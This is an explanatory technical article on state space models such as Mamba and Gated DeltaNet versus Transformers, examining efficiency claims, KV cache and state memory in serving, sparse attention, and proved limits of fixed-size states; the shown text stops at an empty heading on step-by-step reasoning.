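# State space models versus Transformers: what the efficiency and long-context claims have and have not established

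## What are state space models, and what was claimed for them?

A state space model (SSM) is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as text or audio, one element at a time and stores information about earlier elements in a fixed-size memory. The best-known SSMs belong to the Mamba family, which began with Gu and Dao's *Mamba* (2023). The Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, instead keeps a record of every earlier element and goes through the whole record at each step. The fixed-size memory lets an SSM process long inputs with less computation, but it also forces the model to discard information. Since 2023, researchers have been studying when that loss makes the model perform worse.

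### Attention and its cost

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It turns each token so far into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. These layers have to move information between tokens, which Transformers do with attention. For example, completing "her number is" requires the name that came earlier.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, define attention through three vectors that each layer computes for every token. Roughly, the query stands for what the token is looking for, the key is its label, and the value is its content. The layer multiplies the current token's query with the key of each earlier token, which yields a high score where the two vectors point the same way. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output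 is the average of the values under those weights:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The matrices Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and dₖ is the dimension of each key. If a text contains a phonebook, the query at the end of "Anna's number is" can match the key at Anna's entry, and attention can then retrieve the number in one step, however far back the entry is.

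Attention compares every query with every key, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about a million scores, and one of 10,000 tokens needs a hundred million. Language models skip comparisons with later tokens, which halves the count but doesn't change how fast it grows. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) puts the total for t tokens on the order of t²dₖ operations, where dₖ is the length of a key. Shorter keys therefore reduce the work per comparison, but the total still grows quadratically. Vaswani and colleagues compared attention's n²d operations, for n tokens and vectors of length d, with nd² for a conventional recurrent layer. Attention needed fewer operations whenever the text was shorter than the vectors, which was nearly always true when translating single sentences with vectors of 512 numbers.

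A trained Transformer also needs more memory as it generates text. It produces one token at a time, and each new query needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (2026) explains that recomputing them at every step would be wasteful, so the model stores them in a KV cache, which grows with every token. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the cache's size per token as 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number, where a head is one of several copies of attention that run side by side. For Llama-3-70B, an open Transformer with 70 billion parameters, that is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token. A 128,000-token text therefore takes 42 GB, and a million tokens take 328 GB, more than the memory of four H100 accelerators. Sharing keys and values between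 heads, or compressing them, reduces the bytes per token, but the total still grows linearly with length.

### A memory of fixed size

An SSM does without the record. It keeps a state, h, which takes up as much room after a million tokens as after ten, and it updates that state by two equations:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here xₜ is the input at position t and yₜ is the output. Aₜ determines how much of the old state is kept, Bₜ what the new token adds to it, and Cₜ what the layer reads out. Each token requires one update of constant size, so ten times the text takes ten times the work, and there is no cache to store. In exchange, the model gives up direct access to earlier inputs. Substituting the first equation into itself shows that the input from position s reaches the output at position t multiplied by CₜAₜAₜ₋₁…Aₛ₊₁Bₛ. An earlier token can still affect the current output, but only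 through every update in between, and anything one of those updates erases is lost.

The equations are older than deep learning. *State Space Model for New-Generation Network Alternative to Transformers* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces them to the Kalman filter of control engineering, which estimates the hidden state of a system from a stream of measurements. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, turned them into a practical neural network called S4. S4 starts from a differential equation in continuous time and divides time into steps of length Δ, which turns the equation into the recurrence above. Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of A. In earlier work, replacing a random A with one designed to store a compressed history of the input had raised accuracy from 60% to 98% on recognising handwritten digits pixel by pixel.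 S4 made it feasible to compute with such matrices.

In S4, the matrices A, B and C and the step size are learned in training and are the same for every token. The recurrence is therefore equivalent to a convolution, a weighted sum of past inputs in which each weight depends only on how far back the input is. Hardware can compute this for all positions at once during training. S4 did very well on some long inputs, reaching 88% accuracy on Path-X, a visual puzzle fed to the model as 16,384 steps, where all previous models had scored 50%, the same as random guessing. On English text it still trailed Transformers by up to 0.8 points of perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token.

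### Selection

Weighting earlier tokens by distance alone suits language poorly, because an "um" and a phone number may be equally far back when only the phone number is worth keeping. Gu and Dao tested this problem with a task they called Selective Copying, in which a model has to remember a few relevant tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones. A network with S4 layers scored 18.3%, and the same network with their new layer scored 97.0%.

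Mamba's new layer is selective, meaning that its update depends on the current token. At each position, it computes the step size Δₜ and the matrices Bₜ and Cₜ from that token's vector, while A remains a learned constant. The old state is multiplied by exp(ΔₜA), which shrinks it because A is negative.

The effect is easiest to see with a state that is a single number, with A = −1 and B = 1. Gu and Dao prove that the update is then a simple blend of old and new:

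hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜxₜ, where gₜ = 1 − exp(−Δₜ)

With a step of 0.1, exp(−0.1) is about 0.90, so the state keeps 90% of its old content and takes 10% from the new token. With a step of 3, exp(−3) is about 0.05: the state keeps 5% and is otherwise overwritten by the newcomer. (The later papers on Mamba give a simpler term for what the token writes, ΔₜBₜxₜ, with the same decay.)

The steps add up, so after k tokens a stored value has shrunk to exp(−(Δ₁ + … + Δₖ)) of its original size. Twenty tokens at a step of 0.1 leave 13.5%. Gu and Dao start training with steps between 0.001 and 0.1, and even at 0.001 a value falls to 37% after a thousand tokens. To keep half of it over ten thousand tokens, the steps would have to average less than 0.00007. Remembering a phone number therefore takes a large step at the number itself and very small steps at everything that follows. The layer must set each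 step from the current token's vector alone. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) stress in *Beyond State Capacity* that if a question is far back in the text, information about its relevance to the current token must reach that vector through lower layers before it can affect the step size.

A real Mamba layer has many such numbers, typically sixteen for each channel of the input, and they decay at different speeds because each has its own value of A. Gu and Dao also measured which part of the selection mechanism matters most, using language models of about 350 million parameters. Perplexity was 10.93 with no selective parameters. Making only the step size selective lowered it to 9.81, a larger improvement than making only B or only C selective, and making all three selective lowered it to 8.71.

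Selection changes the matrices from token to token, so the convolution shortcut no longer works, and Gu and Dao had to write a special parallel algorithm to train the model at a reasonable speed. That algorithm did not use the matrix-multiplication units for which modern AI chips are specialised, and this led to Mamba-2.

### Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, simplified A until it was one number per step, αₜ, which lies between 0 and 1. That let them rewrite the layer as a close relative of attention. Suppose a Transformer drops the softmax. The output at position t is then the sum of vᵢ(kᵢ·qₜ) over all earlier tokens i, where q, k and v are query, key and value. Ordinary algebra regroups this as (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)qₜ, and the bracket no longer contains the query. It is a matrix of fixed size, so the model can update it token by token and forget the individual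 keys and values:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, with output Sₜqₜ

Linear attention drops the softmax, so the products of past values and keys can be summed into a fixed-size matrix Sₜ before multiplying by the query. Softmax attention can't be regrouped this way because it applies an exponential to each product of query and key, and that exponential can't be split exactly into a query vector and a key vector of finite length. Apart from some details, Mamba-2 is linear attention with a decay factor αₜ, which updates the matrix as Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ.

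Seen this way, the state is a crowded table of associations, and the decay fades all of them at the same rate. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, object that a model which needs to forget one association must then forget the rest equally. Their Gated DeltaNet erases what the state holds under a key before it writes something new there:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

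I is the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged. The term βₜkₜkₜᵀ removes the old value stored under the current key, and βₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it is removed. The decay αₜ can still clear the whole state when needed, such as at the start of an unrelated document.

Suppose a state holds 5 under Anna's key and 3 under Ben's, and the keys have length one and do not overlap. The text then corrects Anna's value to 7.

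| Update rule | Lookup for Anna (should be 7) | Lookup for Ben (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 12 | 3 |
| Mamba-2, α = 0.9 | 11.5 | 2.7 |
| Mamba-2, α = 0.05 | 7.25 | 0.15 |
| Gated DeltaNet, α = 1, β = 1 | 7 | 3 |

Under the Mamba-2 rule, Anna's entry becomes correct only as Ben's disappears. The example makes Gated DeltaNet look slightly better than it is, because its keys are fully separate, while real keys overlap. A state can hold only as many fully separate keys as the key vector has dimensions. Beyond that number, entries interfere with one another under any of these rules.

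The main change in newer versions is that the update can do more to the old state than shrink it. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the update rotate the state. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) doubles the erasing term in Gated DeltaNet, so the update can flip the sign of a stored value as well as delete it.

Gated DeltaNet grew out of linear attention, and many authors would not call it a state space model. A useful name for the wider family is linear recurrent models, meaning all designs with a fixed-size state and compute that grows linearly with sequence length. The family includes S4, the Mambas, Gated DeltaNet and its variant Kimi Delta Attention, and RWKV, an independent line of recurrent language models. A pure model uses only these layers, while a hybrid also includes some attention layers. This distinction matters when reading the evidence because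 a hybrid still has a KV cache, though a smaller one, and can look things up in it.

### What Gu and Dao claimed

In December 2023 Gu and Dao presented Mamba as the first "linear-time sequence model that truly achieves Transformer-quality performance". They claimed greater efficiency than Transformers, equal quality and real use of very long inputs, and any one of these claims could be true while the others were false.

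Gu and Dao argued that Mamba's training time and memory grow linearly with sequence length, and that the time to generate each token stays constant. They reported up to five times the generation throughput of similar-sized Transformers. A fair test runs both models on the same hardware with the best available code for each, and covers a range of lengths, because the advantage of linear growth depends on long inputs. One of their illustrations used an untrained Mamba with 6.9 billion parameters. That is a legitimate way to time a network, but it leaves open how large a Mamba must be to match the quality of a given Transformer.

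Gu and Dao claimed that a Mamba model with about 3 billion parameters outperforms Transformers of its size and matches the quality of those twice as large. This claim depends heavily on the baseline, which was chiefly Pythia, a family of open Transformers trained on the same data for the same number of tokens. They also claimed to match a stronger, more modern Transformer recipe, but tested it only up to about 1.3 billion parameters. A fair test needs equal size, data and training budget, and a Transformer tuned as carefully as the new model. Inventors of an architecture have more reason to tune their own model than its competitors. Gu and Dao wrote that it remained to be seen whether Mamba would still compare well at 7 billion parameters and above.

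The long-input claim is the hardest to test, because processing a long input is easily mistaken for using it. An SSM whose steps are so large that it forgets everything within a hundred tokens can still process a million, with the same small amount of computation per token. Gu and Dao's main evidence was that Mamba's predictions of DNA sequences improved with context up to a million tokens, but the comparison included no Transformer because attention required too much computation at that length. They also trained a two-layer Mamba on sequences of 256 tokens to repeat a pattern it had seen once, and it did so perfectly at lengths up to 1,048,576. This is impressive length generalisation, meaning performance on inputs longer than any in training, but the task had a vocabulary of 16 symbols, so the state had very little to hold. A convincing test would use questions whose answers depend on specific,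 distant parts of the input, require the model to hold many such parts at once, and give a Transformer the same questions.

This calls for a controlled comparison, in which the models share data, size, training budget and tuning effort and differ only in architecture. Such experiments are expensive because they require training both models from scratch. In April 2026, Merrill and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked a large-scale controlled comparison between Transformers and modern hybrids.

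For their own comparison, they started from Olmo 3 7B, an openly documented Transformer, and replaced three of every four layers with Gated DeltaNet. They kept the training recipe as close as they could, over as many as 6 trillion tokens. Gated DeltaNet layers need extra parameters, so they cut the number of heads from 32 to 30 and shortened the keys. The resulting model had 7.0 billion parameters, against 6.8 billion for Olmo 3 7B, and trained at nearly the same speed. Some differences remained: they doubled the batch size in a later training phase, having learned more about learning rates since Olmo 3, and tried a newer method of extending the model to long inputs alongside the old one. They call the result "largely clean" and support it with smaller, fully controlled experiments.

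The comparison with Olmo 3 is limited in two ways. The new model replaces Olmo 3's sliding-window attention layers, which cover only the most recent 4,096 tokens, so the baseline already needed less computation than a Transformer with full attention in every layer. The new model also keeps full attention in a quarter of its layers, so its scores are not evidence that a model with no attention layers would do as well.

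## How much time and memory does linear complexity save in practice?

Olmo Hybrid trained at nearly the same speed as Olmo 3, partly because Olmo 3's sliding windows already kept the work per token constant. Even full attention adds little computation on short texts, because comparing tokens is only part of what a Transformer layer does.

### When the quadratic part starts to matter

Here, each multiplication or addition counts as one operation, and D is the model's width, the length of the vector it uses for each token. In a Transformer layer, multiplying by the four learned matrices that produce the query, key, value and final output takes about 8D² operations per token. The feed-forward block, a small network that expands each vector to about 4D numbers and shrinks it again, takes another 16D². These steps process each token separately, so a text of L tokens takes 24D²L operations, which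 grows linearly with L.

In a Transformer layer of width D, attention compares every pair of tokens in a sequence of length L. Scoring one query against one key takes about 2D operations, and adding the corresponding value to the weighted average takes another 2D, so the L² pairs take about 4DL² operations. The rest of the layer takes about 24D²L, so the pairwise work exceeds it when L is greater than about 6D.

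Many models with about 7 billion parameters have D = 4,096, which puts the threshold at 24,576 tokens. At 2,000 tokens, the comparisons take about 8% as much arithmetic as everything else in the layer. A Gated DeltaNet layer in a hybrid keeps the learned matrices and the feed-forward block, so at that length it can save at most about 7.5% of the arithmetic. The comparisons make up 80% of the total at 100,000 tokens and 98% at a million.

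Code that skips comparisons with later tokens halves the quadratic part, which raises the threshold to 12D, or about 49,000 tokens, though Gu and Dao put the actual speed-up from skipping at about 1.7 times. The threshold also scales with width, so a small experimental model with D = 512 reaches it at about 3,000 tokens. Benchmarks on small models therefore make linear designs look better than they would at the sizes people use.

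These counts describe reading a prompt, when all the tokens are available for parallel processing. Mamba-2 is a recurrence, but it avoids most token-by-token processing by splitting the prompt into chunks, handling each chunk with matrix multiplications, and carrying only the state from one chunk to the next, according to an NVIDIA engineering post (2026). The work therefore runs on the same fast units as attention. For the original Mamba, Gu and Dao timed the core operation alone, with D = 1,024, and found it faster than the best attention code beyond about 2,000 tokens. This crossover comes earlier than 6D because the timing left out the matrices and the feed-forward block, which both designs need.

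### Generating text

When a Transformer generates text, it compares each new token with every earlier one. In that single step, the comparisons again require more computation than everything else once the context exceeds 6D tokens. The accelerator often spends more time fetching numbers from memory than computing with them, so reading the KV cache slows generation well before the context reaches that length.

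Suppose a server runs Llama-3-70B for 64 users at once. The weights take 140 GB at two bytes each, and one pass over them serves the whole batch, but each user needs a separate KV cache of 327,680 bytes per token of context. With 8,000 tokens of context each, the 64 caches total 168 GB, and the server has to read all of it to produce one more token per user. The cache therefore already takes longer to read than the weights at 8,000 tokens, a third of the context length at which a model half as wide would do more arithmetic on the cache than on the weights.

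How much a fixed-size state saves depends on the kind of attention it replaces. Merrill and colleagues calculated the memory one layer needs for a single text of 32,768 tokens, using Olmo 3's configuration and two bytes per number.

| Layer | Memory | Relative to Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention, 32 key-value heads | 512 MiB | 485× |
| Grouped-query attention, 8 key-value heads | 128 MiB | 121× |
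| Sliding window of 4,096 tokens, 8 key-value heads | 16 MiB | 15× |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1.05 MiB | 1× |

Many Transformers use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. The 485-fold saving is relative to a Transformer without this sharing, which is no longer the obvious competitor.

The saving for a whole model is smaller still. Olmo Hybrid uses attention in one of every four layers and Gated DeltaNet in the other three. With grouped-query attention, four of its layers need 128 + 3 × 1.05, or about 131 MiB. With sliding windows in place of Gated DeltaNet, they would need 128 + 3 × 16 = 176 MiB, so the hybrid saves about a quarter. That share shrinks as the text gets longer, because only the attention layer's memory keeps growing. The hybrid saves about three quarters compared with a Transformer that uses grouped-query attention in all four layers,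 which needs 512 MiB.

### How Gu and Dao measured "up to five times"

Gu and Dao found that Mamba generated four to five times as many tokens per second as Transformers of similar size. They gave each model a 2,048-token prompt and timed it generating 128 more tokens on one A100 accelerator with 80 GB of memory, with batch sizes from 1 to 128. The Mamba models had 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and the larger one was untrained. The Transformers had 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, were built like GPT-3, and ran in Hugging Face's general-purpose library. Gu and Dao attributed Mamba's higher throughput to its lack of a KV cache, which allowed much larger batches.

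Memory can explain the fivefold gap, but the arithmetic of attention can't, because the texts were less than a tenth as long as the 6D threshold for the larger model. A GPT-3-style model of that size, with 32 layers and D = 4,096, needs about half a megabyte of cache per token at two bytes per number, or 1.1 GB per text. A batch of 64 would need 73 GB of cache and 13 GB of weights, more than the card holds. With grouped-query attention and 8 key-value heads, even a batch of 128 would need only 37 GB of cache. The measurement was fair for the baseline that Gu and Dao chose, but a Transformer with shared keys and values, running in an optimised serving system, would probably narrow the gap considerably.

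Training showed no such advantage. During training, a model has to store intermediate results for every position, whatever the size of its state. With 125 million parameters and batches of 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens, Mamba used 38.2 GB and a well-optimised Transformer used 34.5 GB.

Weak baselines can inflate the saving much further. *Benchmarking the Computational and Representational Efficiency of State Space Models against Transformers* (Koledoye, Unachukwu and colleagues, 2026) compared untrained models of about 50 million parameters on synthetic therapy transcripts. At 4,096 tokens Mamba used 12.5 times less memory and ran 10.7 times faster, and at 8,192 tokens the Transformer ran out of memory. The Transformer stored the full table of attention scores for every head in every layer, whereas its KV cache at 8,192 tokens would have taken only about 0.27 GB. The model width was 512, so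 the texts were also long enough for comparisons between tokens to dominate the Transformer's computation. The result is a reasonable warning about naive implementations, but it is little evidence of how a large Transformer performs in a modern serving system.

### Moving the state

A fixed-size state can still be large. Liou, Nover and colleagues (2026) found in *ReplaySSM* that reading and writing the state can be the slowest part of generation in hybrids that companies already deploy. This criticism comes partly from Tri Dao, a co-author who also co-invented Mamba.

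Liou and colleagues' main example is Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter hybrid from NVIDIA with 40 Mamba-2 layers and 8 attention layers. Each Mamba-2 layer keeps a 4 MiB state per text. An attention layer needs 0.5 KiB per token, so one state takes as much memory as 8,192 tokens of an attention layer's KV cache. For each new token, the accelerator loads the state, updates it and stores it again, which moves 8 MiB per layer, or 320 MiB for all 40 layers. The eight attention layers only load their caches, which total 4 KiB per token of context. They therefore move fewer bytes than the Mamba-2 layers until the context reaches about 82,000 tokens. When Liou and colleagues timed the model with 256 texts at once, the Mamba-2 layers remained the largest part of the delay up to about 100,000 tokens.

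An H100 accelerator must do about 20 operations per byte fetched from memory to keep its ordinary arithmetic units busy, but a Mamba-2 state update does fewer than one. Larger batches don't raise this ratio, because each text has its own state.

ReplaySSM reduces memory traffic by writing the state less often. It keeps an older copy of the state and a short list of the inputs since then, and combines them to produce each output. Apart from rounding, this gives the same result as updating the state at every step. After 16 tokens, it updates the state with the listed inputs and writes it once. This reduces the state's memory traffic in Nemotron-3-Super to about 58% of what it was. The speed-ups below are for generating a token with the whole model, compared with a tuned version of vLLM, a widely used serving system.

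| Hybrid model | Recurrent layers | 1 text at a time | 256 texts at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano, 4B | Mamba-2 | 0.98× | 1.47× |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120B | Mamba-2 | 0.96× | 1.42× |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | Gated DeltaNet | 0.99× | 1.27× |
| Qwen3.5, 122B | Gated DeltaNet | 0.96× | 1.20× |

With a single text, the method is slightly slower than the baseline. The original code used only 9% to 22% of the available memory bandwidth, so reducing the traffic gained nothing. The experiment supports only the conclusion that the state traffic of recurrent layers is a bottleneck when a server handles many users with short or medium contexts, not that these layers are slow in general. Commercial services often face this situation, but people running a model on their own machine rarely do.

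Another way to reduce the traffic is to store the state with fewer bits. Rounding is riskier here than in a KV cache, where a Transformer rounds each key and value only once. A recurrent layer computes each new state from the last one, so a rounding error can affect all later states. Liou and colleagues found that 16-bit and 8-bit states did about as well as the usual 32-bit ones. A 4-bit state lowered accuracy by an average of 13 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 11 points on hard mathematics problems and 6 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test.

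The averages hide large differences between models. The smallest Nemotron lost between 21 and 42 points on the three tests, while the other three models lost at most 3 points on mathematics and MMLU-Pro. Losses grew with answer length. On GPQA-Diamond, Nemotron-3-Super lost 28 points on the quarter of questions with the longest answers (median 61,000 tokens), but at most 2 points on the half with the shortest answers. Some of this loss came from unfinished answers, as 21% hit the length limit, compared with 6% at full precision. On a retrieval test with prompts of about 130,000 tokens and very short answers, the 4-bit state did no measurable harm, but the researchers rounded the state only during generation, so that test involved very few roundings.

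Keeping two copies of the state fixed most of the problem. The model reads outputs from a 4-bit copy and updates a more precise one, so the 4-bit rounding never enters the recurrence. With a 16-bit second copy, the average accuracy loss on GPQA-Diamond fell from 13 points to 2.4.

### Undoing and reusing work

Serving systems rely on two shortcuts that require going back to an earlier point in the text, which is easy with a KV cache and hard with a recurrent state. A KV cache has a separate entry for each token, so the system can drop the last few entries and continue. A recurrent state blends all the tokens together, so there is no efficient way to remove the last few.

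The first shortcut is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, keeping those it accepts. *The Mamba in the Llama* (2024) pointed out that recurrent models gain less from this because they have to rewind a large state whenever a token is rejected. To allow this, vLLM saves a full copy of the state after every drafted token. In the tests by Liou and colleagues, with 256 texts at a time, Nemotron-3-Super generated 6,807 tokens per second without speculation. Checking two tokens at a time raised this to 9,551, but checking eight lowered it to 5,644 because copying the state took more time than drafting saved. ReplaySSM stores inputs rather than states, so it can reject a token by ignoring the most recent inputs. When checking four tokens at a time for 512 texts, it generated 1.85 times as many tokens as vLLM's speculation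 on Nemotron-3-Super and 2.1 times as many on the larger Qwen model.

Prefix caching is the other shortcut. When requests begin with the same text, the server stores its computation for that text and processes only what is new. This matters a great deal for agents, which repeatedly send the model the same instructions and history. According to Franzen (2026) in VentureBeat, DeepSeek charges $0.15 per million fresh input tokens outside peak hours and $0.003 for tokens it has already cached, a fiftieth of the price.

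*HiState* (2026) gives an example of why reusing a saved prefix is difficult for hybrids. A server has processed tokens 0 to 7 and saved the state after token 7, and a new request shares only tokens 0 to 5. The attention layers can reuse their entries for those six tokens. The recurrent layers need the state after token 5, which no longer exists, so the server has to process all six tokens again. *Marconi* (2024), an early prefix-caching system for hybrids, described this as "all or nothing" reuse.

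The obvious remedy is to save the state at many points, but saved states are large. In Nemotron-3-Super, one snapshot of all 40 states takes 160 MiB, as much as the model's KV cache for about 41,000 tokens. *PrefixChain* (2026) reports that when many users share a server, only a few snapshots fit in memory, and the server discards many before it can reuse them. *Sparse Prefix Caching for Hybrid and Recurrent LLM Serving* (2026) uses optimisation to choose a limited number of states to save, and recomputes from the nearest earlier one when a request branches off between them.

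Saving states at the wrong points can add only a modest amount of reprocessing. vLLM saves states only at fixed intervals, every 528 tokens for the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B and every 1,568 for Falcon-H1-7B. *FrontierReplay* (2026) found that, across four public workloads and with unlimited room for the KV cache, the server had to reprocess 2% to 8% of reusable tokens on Qwen and 6% to 20% on Falcon. If reprocessed tokens cost fifty times as much as cached ones, though, missing even 2% would roughly double the input bill. When a conversation only ever continues from its end, recurrence lets caching use less memory, because a pure recurrent model needs a single state to resume it, however long the history.

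### Attention became cheaper too

While some researchers were making recurrent models practical, others were making attention more efficient, so the Transformer baseline has improved since 2023. FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, computes the attention scores in small blocks inside the chip's fast memory and never writes the full table to main memory. It produces the same result with the same number of comparisons, but avoids the quadratic memory use that made Koledoye's Transformer fail.

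Other methods shrink the KV cache. DeepSeek's latent attention stores one compressed vector per token, from which the model can derive the keys and values of all heads. Each cache entry is smaller, but the model still compares every new token with all earlier ones.

Trained sparse attention reduces the number of those comparisons. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a "lightning indexer" that scores the relevance of every earlier token using small query and key vectors. The model runs ordinary attention over only the highest-scoring tokens, for example 2,048 out of 128,000. DeepSeek added this to an existing model by continuing its training, and Zhipu AI did the same with a much smaller training budget. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that sparse attention reduced the attention computation on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2, with long-context scores close to those of the original model.

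That is far less than the drop from 128,000 tokens to 2,048 might suggest. One reason, which Ding (2026) notes in *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs*, is that the indexer still looks at every earlier token, so total computation remains quadratic, though with a much smaller constant. Selection also delays generation, because attention can't start until selection finishes. *Predict, Reuse, and Repair* (2026) measured this delay for two other sparse methods on a 9-billion-parameter model and found that it grew with the context.

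Sparse attention alone doesn't shrink the KV cache, since any earlier token might be needed later. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) therefore merges the entries of neighbouring tokens before selecting among them. In some layers, it compresses more heavily and attends to all the compressed entries. With a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 and 10% as much KV cache. The smaller one needs 10% as much computation and 7% as much cache, partly because it is a smaller model.

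DeepSeek's next model, V4.1-Flash, reduced the cache further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its technical report, lists cache sharing between layers and a 4-bit KV cache among the changes. DeepSeek (2026) says the cache needs a quarter of the accelerator memory that the previous generation used, and the company's Chinese-language announcement (DeepSeek, 2026) reports a 437-fold reduction since its first model. According to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026), the part of the cache that must stay in accelerator memory now takes 890 bytes per token.

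| Model | Type | Cache per token | Total at 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | Transformer, grouped-query attention | 327,680 bytes | 328 GB |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120B | Hybrid with Mamba-2 | 4,096 bytes | 4.3 GB, including 0.17 GB of state |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 552B | Compressed sparse attention | 890 bytes | 0.9 GB |

The models differ in size, precision and number of attention layers, so the table is not a controlled comparison. It does show that a model with no recurrent layers can have a smaller cache than a current hybrid. A pure SSM would still need less memory at this length, and the gap would widen as the context grows, but its advantage over the best attention designs is now far smaller than the 485-fold figure for a single layer.

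Sparse attention may also have drawbacks. Ding proves that it can do hardly better than guessing on a task that full attention solves perfectly in two layers. The model has to combine bits scattered across the whole input into an address and then look up the entry at that address. The proof applies when the number of selected tokens is small relative to the input and the depth of the network. But Ding's matching construction shows that three layers that each select 2,048 tokens are enough for a table of about four million entries, and real models have dozens of layers. Ding also suggests that sparse attention may help explain why open models have recently fallen further behind closed ones. The timing fits, but Ding concedes that computing power and training methods also play a role, and the developers of closed models rarely publish enough about their architectures for anyone to check.

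Developers can also combine the two approaches. According to Ding's survey of open models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) combines recurrent layers that use Kimi Delta Attention with sparse attention layers.

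## What is a fixed-size state provably unable to do?

A recurrent layer's fixed-size state can't record everything in a long enough text. Researchers have proved memory limits that hold for every design with a fixed-size state. They have also proved limits on what a layer can compute, some of which affect Transformers more than recurrent models.

### The counting argument

The simplest limit is on copying. A model reads a random string of L tokens from an alphabet of D symbols, then a marker, and must reproduce the string. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener et al., 2024) observes that a recurrent model's output after the marker depends on the string only through the model's state. If two strings lead to the same state, the model gives the same output for both, so it copies at least one of them wrongly.

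A state of 3 bits has 8 possible values, but there are 16 four-letter strings over a two-letter alphabet, so a model that must reproduce the string from that state gets at least half of them wrong. In general, a model with |S| possible states fails on a random string of L letters from an alphabet of D letters with probability at least 1 − |S|/Dᴸ. To succeed half the time, it needs a state of at least L log₂D − 1 bits, so the state must grow in proportion to the string's length. This holds however many parameters or how much computing time the model has, so it applies to S4, Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and any future recurrent design with a fixed-size state.

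Jelassi and colleagues also construct a two-layer Transformer that can copy a string. It takes the last n tokens it has written, finds where they occur in the original string, and writes the token that follows. This fails only if some run of n tokens occurs twice in the string. For a random string of L tokens from a vocabulary of D, the chance of that is below L²/Dⁿ, which is less than one in 200,000 for 1,000 random letters and n = 8. The Transformer's width grows only with the logarithm of the string's length, but its KV cache grows in proportion to the length. The counting argument implies that no model could copy such strings with much less memory.

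### How tightly the limit binds

Models of the size people use are far from this limit. In Olmo Hybrid, each Gated DeltaNet layer has 30 heads, and each head's state is a matrix of 192 × 96 numbers. Each layer therefore stores 552,960 numbers, or about 8.8 million bits at 16 bits each. A random token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 16.6 bits, so 32,768 of them take about 0.54 million bits, a sixteenth of what one layer can hold. By this measure, a single layer has room for about 530,000 tokens. Real text is more predictable, so it takes fewer bits per token.

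Retrieving the information is harder, because key vectors here have 96 dimensions and entries interfere once a head holds more than 96 keys. After 96 independent keys, every further key is a weighted sum of those. If the next key equals 0.6 times Anna's key plus 0.8 times Ben's, looking it up returns 0.6 times Anna's value plus 0.8 times Ben's, regardless of which value the text paired with that key.

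One head can therefore return exact answers for at most 96 arbitrary associations, and all 30 heads for at most 2,880 if they divide the associations perfectly. At 16.6 bits per stored token, that is about 48,000 bits, or half a per cent of the layer's raw capacity. The lookups don't have to be exact, because the right token only has to score higher than every other token. For random keys and values, errors from overlapping keys partly cancel, so a rough estimate gives several hundred usable associations per head, which is still a small fraction of the raw capacity.

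Jelassi and colleagues recognised that real models may have states too large for their bound to matter, and tested this by training models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters. A 300-letter string takes about 1,400 bits, which would fit in 89 numbers of 16 bits each. Mamba still needed about 100 times as many training examples as the Transformer to learn the task. Running out of room in the state can't explain that gap, and it probably doesn't explain the recall failures of trained models at ordinary lengths.

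### Picking out a token by its content

A single S4 layer weights earlier tokens only by distance, so it can't pick one out by its content. *State Space Models Are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (Nishikawa and Suzuki, 2024) proves that feed-forward layers before and after the SSM layer remove this weakness. The construction returns, to any desired accuracy, the value whose key best matches the query, as long as the best match leads by a fixed margin. Two SSM layers built this way can copy a string or do associative recall, in which the model reads pairs such as "c 2 a 5 d 1" followed by "a" and has to answer "5".

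The number of parameters in the copying model grows only as a power of the logarithm of the string's length, and Nishikawa and Suzuki write that this avoids the need for memory that grows linearly. Their theorem bounds the number of parameters, whereas the counting argument bounds the number of bits in the state, so both can hold if each number in the state carries more digits as the string gets longer. A model that stores its state in 16-bit numbers can't add digits in this way.

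The theorem also describes growth rates, not models anyone could build. For copying, its bound on layer width includes the 42nd power of the logarithm of the string's length, which for 1,000 tokens is more than 10³⁵. Nishikawa and Suzuki did not study whether training finds such solutions, and they left out selective models such as Mamba. In their small experiments, two-layer SSMs with sufficiently deep feed-forward layers matched Transformers on copying and associative recall, and did better than single-layer SSMs, especially when the state was small. These results are good evidence that SSMs can select by content, but they do not change the limit on memory.

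### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

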